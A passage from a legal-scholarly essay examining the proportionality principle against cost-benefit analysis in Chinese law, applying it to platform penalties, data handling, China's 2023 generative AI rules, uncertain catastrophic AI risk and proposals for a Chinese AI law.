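Dai and Chang have a decent answer to Peters on transparency, since traders can dispute a reviewer's "40" more easily than "a modest burden". Dai and Chang also object to the contrast between rights and welfare. Pandemic restrictions reduce personal liberty to protect public health, but the people whose lives they protect have a right to life. The same applies to the licence, which is justified as protecting customers' property rights. A reviewer who classifies the traders' interest as a right and the customers' as a public interest may have biased the result before weighing them.

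Ye Huicheng's defence of proportionality avoids this objection because it does not automatically favour the person whose right the state restricts. Ye sees the principle as a way of balancing basic rights against each other or against the public interest, with neither side having absolute priority. The state may restrict a right if the public interest outweighs it.

What Ye adds is a limit on how the state may pursue its aim, taken from the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

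1. The act itself is good or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately weighty reason to allow the bad effect.

A doctor may therefore give a pregnant woman treatment that will save her life but end the pregnancy, because the loss of the fetus is not what cures her. Ye applies the same reasoning to the state, which may restrict rights as an unavoidable side effect but not as a means to its goal. Cost-benefit analysis has no such limit, and Ye fears that maximizing total welfare will turn some people's rights into tools for benefiting others.

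The distinction is hard to apply to regulation. Ye thinks the Bavarian pharmacy law failed because restricting the applicant's trade was not an unavoidable side effect of protecting the public. Ye contrasts this with *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty*, a 1926 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld a zoning ordinance that made it difficult to develop a company's 68 acres for industry and reduced their value. Ye treats the company's loss as a side effect of orderly town planning.

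But the village kept industry away by forbidding it, much as Bavaria kept new pharmacies away by refusing to license them. In both cases the restriction looks like the means. The repair licence has the same problem, because it prevents fraud by stopping unlicensed traders from working. Applied strictly, Ye's third condition would rule out much ordinary regulation. Ye admits that critics doubt that anyone can separate intended from merely foreseen effects, and suggests that reviewers look for the state's intention in the text, the legislative debates and the actual link between a measure and its stated aim.

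Ye thinks analysts would misunderstand rights by putting them on a common scale with welfare, even if they found one, because reasoning about rights concerns what people deserve and what justice requires. This argument does not depend on double effect. Ye would not let officials freely exchange rights for welfare, but does not go as far as the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who called rights trumps over the background reasons for political decisions.

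This argument is also a problem for proportionality, because its last stage weighs rights against other things. Ye acknowledges this and replies that judges have no better way to settle conflicts between rights. Ye also reports Dai Xin's retort that if proportionality requires special respect for a particular right, people should call it the principle of that right.

Lei Lei (2025), in *比例原则的规范论基础与方法论定位*, argues that proportionality is a framework of argument that relates means to ends and does not supply a substantive standard. It makes only a "thin" demand for rationality, so judges have to bring in the values, facts and legal doctrine. Lei therefore rejects the idea that proportionality is the same as cost-benefit analysis, but allows judges to borrow from cost-benefit analysis where appropriate. To make the principle more precise and objective, Lei combines Alexy's Weight Formula with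 a theory of rational discussion.

This is close to Liu's combination of calculation and discussion, and it answers part of Dai and Chang's complaint. A framework can leave some figures for others to supply without being a defective calculation, but it still has to direct judges to the right comparison. If the necessity stage rules out registration because registration prevents slightly less fraud, a judge who follows the framework may never consider the option with the largest net gain.

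### Whether gains to others can offset harm to a right

Much of this dispute is about whether a large enough gain to other people can make up for harm to somebody's right. Dai and Chang can give rights extra protection without abandoning their method, because they allow analysts to adjust the weights. Suppose the city counts each unit of harm to the traders twice. Licensing is then ruled out because it has a net loss of 15 (65 minus 80), while registration still has a net gain of 40 (60 minus 20).

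However, a large enough gain will always outweigh a harm that is given a fixed weight. If the city counted the harm a hundred times, the total would be 4,000 units, and the licence would pass again once it prevented 4,001 units of fraud. This may be acceptable for a trading licence, but it is much less acceptable for torture, where most people would not want the answer to depend on how many others benefit.

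Ordinary proportionality doesn't rule out such an exchange either, because a big enough public gain can outweigh a right at the balancing stage. Mei Yang therefore concludes that the principle protects only relative rights, which the state may limit, and not rights from which the state may never depart. Dai and Chang similarly see no reason to balance where society agrees that a right must always win. Lei disagrees and thinks the principle can apply even to absolute rights and in emergencies.

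Mei's position seems safer. A right that a reviewer can find outweighed is not absolute, so weighing an absolute right would be a formality.

For all other rights, the disagreement is about how much weight they should have against a gain in total welfare. In *权利优先性的困境及其解决*, Liu Yeshen sets out three difficulties for the view that rights take priority over total welfare. Many rights may exist because they increase total welfare. Even rights with another basis give way to important social interests when circumstances change. And a right that holds in normal times may have to yield in an emergency. Liu Yeshen still thinks people can defend the priority of rights if they first clear up some misunderstandings about what rights are.

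A broader idea of efficiency does not fully resolve the disagreement. Wang Peng-Hsiang and Chang Yun-chien, in *論經濟分析在法學方法之運用*, distinguish two kinds. First-order efficiency is itself a goal, such as putting resources to their most productive use. Second-order efficiency is the best achievable combination of goals that may conflict, and rights could be among those goals. Ye objects that cost-benefit analysis then admits every possible moral reason and is no longer a distinctive method. Ye is largely right. If analysts may include any value at any weight, the method can hardly give a wrong answer, but it gives little guidance until somebody chooses the weights.

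Liu Quan's own theory contains the same tension. Liu gives balancing two functions: preventing excessive harm to rights and promoting the welfare of society as a whole. Both usually favour the same measure, as when registration replaces licensing. But they can conflict, because a total does not show who bears the loss. The licence's cost of 40 could mean that forty traders each lose an afternoon or that one loses a livelihood. The ratio is about 1.6 in both cases, so the reviewer needs a view about rights to explain why the second is worse.

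For this reason, reviewers have good reason to use cost-benefit analysis within the proportionality test rather than in place of it. The figures can show that a measure such as the licence is wasteful, if the reviewer compares several options. The reviewer still has to decide openly, and with reasons, how much one person should have to lose for the benefit of others, because the figures cannot determine that.

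## From limits on the state to rules for data, platforms and AI

A city that licenses home-repair traders is a public authority, but private companies hold much of the data about those traders' customers. In his 2021 article on personal information, Liu extends the proportionality principle to these companies through the legal requirements of legitimacy and necessity.

His reason is that consent no longer protects people well. He finds that asking users to agree has increasingly become a formality, and the law allows exceptions to the consent requirement. The company is usually much more powerful than the user, so the user's agreement is poor evidence that the terms are fair.

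Liu would allow a company to use data for a new purpose if people could reasonably expect that use. A navigation app that collects locations to plan routes could probably use them to predict traffic jams, but it could hardly sell them to insurers.

His necessity test includes both the rule of least harm and a requirement that the company take the measures needed to keep the information safe. A clinic that asks patients only for a phone number but keeps the numbers on an unprotected server meets the first requirement and fails the second.

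The traditional test only establishes whether the state has gone too far. A ban on insufficient protection matters for AI because it can also require someone to do more. Liu places this duty on whoever handles the data, so a duty on the state to regulate AI companies would be a further step.

### Platforms that make and enforce rules

Liu (2020), in *网络平台的公共性及其实现*, explains that large online platforms resemble authorities because they write rules for their users, punish those who break them and settle disputes. He calls this "private power", drawing on Max Weber's idea of power as the chance to impose one's will despite resistance. For example, the shopping platform Taobao can warn a seller, move the seller's goods down the search results or close the shop. A seller who leaves Taobao loses the reputation built there.

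Ordinary private law has done little to help sellers. One seller sued the company behind Pinduoduo over a rule that made sellers of fake goods pay ten times their sales. A Shanghai court held that this was not an ordinary contractual penalty because the money went to consumers. It left businesses to judge whether the amount was reasonable. In a case against Tmall, the court refused to assess whether the platform's standards for renewing a shop's contract were reasonable.

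Liu wants platforms to try warnings and orders to correct the problem before imposing harsher penalties, and to collect only the data they need. He also wants them to stop using algorithms to charge some customers more for the same product.

Liu (2025) applies proportionality to platform penalties in *互联网平台处罚权的法律规制*. A platform may not punish sellers in order to hurt its rivals. China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in a case where the company had punished merchants who refused to deal with it exclusively. A platform should not ban an account permanently if a temporary ban would work. It should also avoid a permanent ban that would bankrupt a business and put many people out of work if a fine or another penalty is available.

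Liu cites a 2021 government guideline that forbids food-delivery platforms to judge couriers by the "strictest algorithm" and calls for a moderate standard instead. This applies the necessity stage to an algorithm's settings. He also wants a person to investigate whenever a user disputes an automatically detected violation. This second point is more about getting the facts right, because any penalty is disproportionate if there was no violation.

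Mei Yang rejects extending the principle to private parties at all. Mei argues that it protects people from the state, while private law rests on free agreement and already deals with bullying through good faith and the ban on abusing one's rights. Liu replies that platforms affect many of their users' basic rights, and that such rights have some force between private parties. Zhang Lanlan (2022) takes a middle position in *比例原则的私法适用何以可能？*. Zhang argues that the principle mainly binds the state when it makes private law, and applies to privately made rules only as a last resort, where private autonomy has gone too far or falls short.

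Zhang's position suits a platform that sellers depend on better than it suits a small hobby forum. Some judges have already moved toward this position. In a case about a platform that punished a user over "likes", a Shanghai court said that penalties should be a last resort and found that the company had not proved any real harm to order on the platform. Liu accepts that treating platforms exactly like government would raise their costs and could block new business models. He would use cost-benefit analysis to decide how far to treat them that way.

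Mei's objection matters for an AI law only when an AI company itself imposes the burden, for example by closing a customer's account. When a ministry orders developers to test their models, a state body is restricting private parties, which is the relationship Mei has in mind. Mei also accepts that the principle can apply to lawmaking that restricts rights.

The principle also covers the state's own use of algorithms without being extended. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, applies it to the data that regulators collect and share, and proposes letting people refuse a fully automated decision. Chen Tianxiang (2024), in *算法治理适用比例原则的法理*, infers from the necessity stage that officials may reject an algorithm's recommendation and that public bodies may decline to buy an algorithm. Chen adds that the principle should encourage officials to act as well as to hold back.

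### Inclusive and prudent regulation

In his 2022 article on the digital economy, Liu discusses the state as a regulator and describes two attitudes to new technology. Some regulators wait until serious harm is very likely, while others act early as a precaution. He attributes the difference to optimism and pessimism about technology, and doubts that anyone can reconcile the two.

His Chinese examples include cases where the state may have regulated too loosely or too strictly. Regulators let online peer-to-peer lending grow after the first platform opened in 2007, until a wave of platforms collapsed in 2018 and investors lost heavily. In 2017 they banned initial coin offerings, in which start-ups raise money by selling digital tokens, although Germany and Singapore were regulating them by type. Facial recognition spread widely before China had specific rules for it. By the time a 2021 law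 classed face data as sensitive, companies and others had already collected a great deal of it.

To choose between measures, Liu recommends regulatory impact analysis, which he describes as the proportionality principle applied to regulation. Its four steps match the four stages of his proportionality test. Regulators consider the state of the economy, public expectations and the cost of regulating when they set the aim. They compare the burdens on businesses at the third step and use cost-benefit analysis at the fourth.

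Zhang, Cheng and Fan, in *On the Selection and Design of Data Governance Rules*, combine the two methods in a similar way for data.

Liu counts public spending at the fourth step but not at the third. A regulator could therefore choose costly inspections of repair traders at step three, then reject them at step four. It would have to go back to licensing, but Liu's steps do not provide for going back.

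Liu recommends that regulators hold back and watch when it is unclear where an industry is heading. Jilin province, for example, has given new kinds of business an observation period of one or two years. Regulators can also set up a sandbox, in which companies test a product under relaxed rules while officials monitor the risks. China began trying this for car safety in 2022. But Liu thinks regulators should step in at once if the danger becomes clear or a business crosses a safety line, because a technology is hard to regulate once many people use it and are happy with it.

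In his articles on platforms and the digital economy, Liu mentions AI only in passing and proposes no AI law, so applying his test to AI rules is an inference from his theory.

### The 2023 rules on generative AI

China's rules on generative AI are a convenient test case because the government softened them within three months. In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that covered these systems from development to public service. Seven government bodies then issued interim measures in July. 川島 (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the draft as heavily weighted towards control and the interim measures as a sharp turn towards innovation.

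| Subject | April draft | July measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Prohibited output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Systems not offered to the public in China | No express exemption | Exempt |

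The two texts differ little at the purpose stage of Liu's test. Both have the legitimate aim of protecting people from fraud and false medical advice, and both require content to respect core socialist values. Critics of political censorship would want to object at this stage, but reviewers who work for China's legislature are unlikely to uphold the objection. Mei cites the former German constitutional judge Dieter Grimm, who found that hardly any law in Germany had failed for lack of a legitimate purpose. The AI rules would probably pass this stage just as easily.

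The suitability test separates the April wording from the July wording. A language model produces likely text and sometimes invents facts, so no developer could guarantee that all the model's output would be true. The April wording might have pushed companies to try harder, which is enough on a lenient reading of suitability. But Wang Xu's stricter version, which considers whether people can comply, would count against it. Companies can carry out the July duty, although "effective measures" is vague enough to make enforcement difficult.

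At the necessity stage, the reviewer would compare retraining with filtering. If a filter blocked the prohibited output just as well, a duty to retrain would be excessive. However, a filter may miss a reworded request, so filtering is another milder measure that works almost as well.

The exemption for systems that the public cannot use is easier to defend. A chatbot that never leaves a laboratory cannot mislead the public, so covering it to prevent deception would add a burden with no benefit. But if the aim is to stop somebody from building or stealing a dangerous system, the risk begins in the laboratory, and exempting it may leave people with too little protection.

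For balancing, the reviewer would need to know how much harmful output each version prevents and how much compliance costs, especially for small developers. Even without those figures, the April accuracy rule looks hard to justify. If the rule is taken literally, a provider could comply only by not offering the service, and the public would lose all of the service's benefits. The July rule avoids that loss, but this doesn't prove that it protects people enough.

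### When nobody knows how likely the harm is

False answers from chatbots are common enough to study, but some of the harms that people fear from AI have never happened. The proportionality test handles these badly because the result depends on who has to prove what. No one can show that a milder measure would prevent an unprecedented accident equally well, so a strict measure will nearly always pass the necessity stage. But if the regulator has to prove that the strict measure would prevent the accident, the measure will nearly always fail the suitability stage.

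Balancing has a similar problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licence for powerful AI models costs developers 40 units and would prevent an accident that costs 10,000. The licence would prevent an average loss of 100 units if the chance of the accident is 1%, but only 10 if it is 0.1%. It breaks even at 0.4%, so experts whose estimates range from 0.1% to 1% could still disagree about whether the licence is worthwhile, even if they agree on everything else.

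Alexy's Weight Formula does not help much. The highest score on its simplest scale is 4, so a catastrophe may score no higher than a ruined business. The reliability score then lowers the catastrophe's weight further because the evidence is weak.

Liu's ban on insufficient protection is a partial answer. If lawmakers had the same duty as data handlers, they could not treat a lack of proof as a reason to do nothing. Regulation would then have a lower limit, set by the duty to protect, as well as an upper limit, set by the rule against excessive harm.

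However, both limits depend on the same unknown probability. The licence is excessive if the probability is 0.1%, but if it is 1%, going without the licence leaves people underprotected unless another measure would protect them adequately. The duty requires lawmakers to consider the possibility of underprotection, but it does not settle which estimate to use or how much risk people should have to accept.

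Liu's observation periods and sandboxes could narrow the range of estimates. They work well if early failures are small and reversible, as when a payment app overcharges a few hundred customers. They are much less reassuring if the first serious failure could be catastrophic, or if the danger appears only once millions of people use the system. In such cases, an inexpensive duty to test models and report accidents is a better first step. Even the lower estimate might justify it, and it would produce evidence for deciding on the licence.

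Mei thinks officials in a war or a similarly extreme crisis have no time to work through the stages of the proportionality test, and that the public interest then overrides everything else. This is a weak reason not to apply the test to an AI law, which takes months or years to draft. It is a stronger reason not to apply it to an order to shut down a dangerous system within minutes, although lawmakers could still assess the emergency power before anybody used it.

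Mei also accepts the principle in less extreme emergencies. During the Covid-19 epidemic, Chinese authorities sorted areas by risk and applied stricter measures to the riskier ones. Mei considers that proportionate, and several scholars want to regulate AI in much the same way.

### Proposals for a Chinese AI law

*人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理* (2024) proposes that China grade AI systems by risk under the proportionality principle and match their legal duties to the grade. It takes the EU's AI Act as a model and adds sandboxes, in which companies would be exempt from some duties. Grading makes the necessity stage easier to apply. A recipe app and a cancer-diagnosis tool may use similar software, but a lawmaker who gave the app the duties suited to the diagnostic tool would clearly be overburdening the app.

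A fixed grade can also be wrong, since people may start using the recipe app to plan diets for diabetics. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, would therefore adjust the rules to the setting where people use a system, to avoid both too much and too little control. These two aims are close to the two halves of Liu's necessity test. Xu and Zhang also want a clear safety minimum, and warn against treating every question about AI as a security question.

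*中國人工智能立法*, a June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, objects to building a law around lists of risks. It criticises treating AI as uniform when systems differ in ability, stage of development and use. The essay traces many of the risks to a mismatch between a system's capability (能) and its intelligence (智), and argues that the law should make both fit the task. This is a fair warning about crude lists, but lawmakers would still have to assess what harm a poor fit would cause and how serious it would be.

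Wang Yi (2026), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, starts from the purpose of AI law in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*. Wang thinks lawmakers get stuck when they trade safety, efficiency and innovation against one another, because each gain looks like somebody else's loss. Wang would make trust the central purpose and use it to coordinate the other three. In Wang's view, law builds trust by setting out people's rights and duties and giving them a remedy when things go wrong. Wang keeps risk grading, but as one of several principles that serve trust.

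Wang is right that proportionality does not determine what an AI law is for. But trust is hard to test as a purpose, because a government can raise it either by making systems safer or by persuading people that they already are, and only the first deserves support. Liu requires a data handler's purpose to be specific. By that standard, lawmakers would have to say what people should be able to trust a system to do. For a diagnostic tool, that might be to miss few cancers and keep patients' records private. Reviewers could test a measure against those aims, but they would still have to weigh safety and privacy against cost.

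Scholars have already written several complete drafts of an AI law. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced a model law in August 2023, which appeared in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Another group wrote the draft in Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, which sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse and allows developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases. Neither draft is an official bill. When Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024) discussed the project in *人工智能法*, the journal's editors noted that scholars still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and detailed rules.

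According to the *Twenty-First Century* essay, China had committed by June 2026 to doing more research on AI legislation and drafting a law. Its AI rules remain scattered across different areas of law, and Wang finds both gaps and duplication in them.

In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu recommends legislating quickly in small steps, since the wider effects of a new technology may take a decade to appear. Small steps would suit Liu's preference for trials, because lawmakers could correct a bad rule before it did much damage. But companies would find it harder to plan when they can't predict the rules, a problem Liu recognises in flexible regulation generally.
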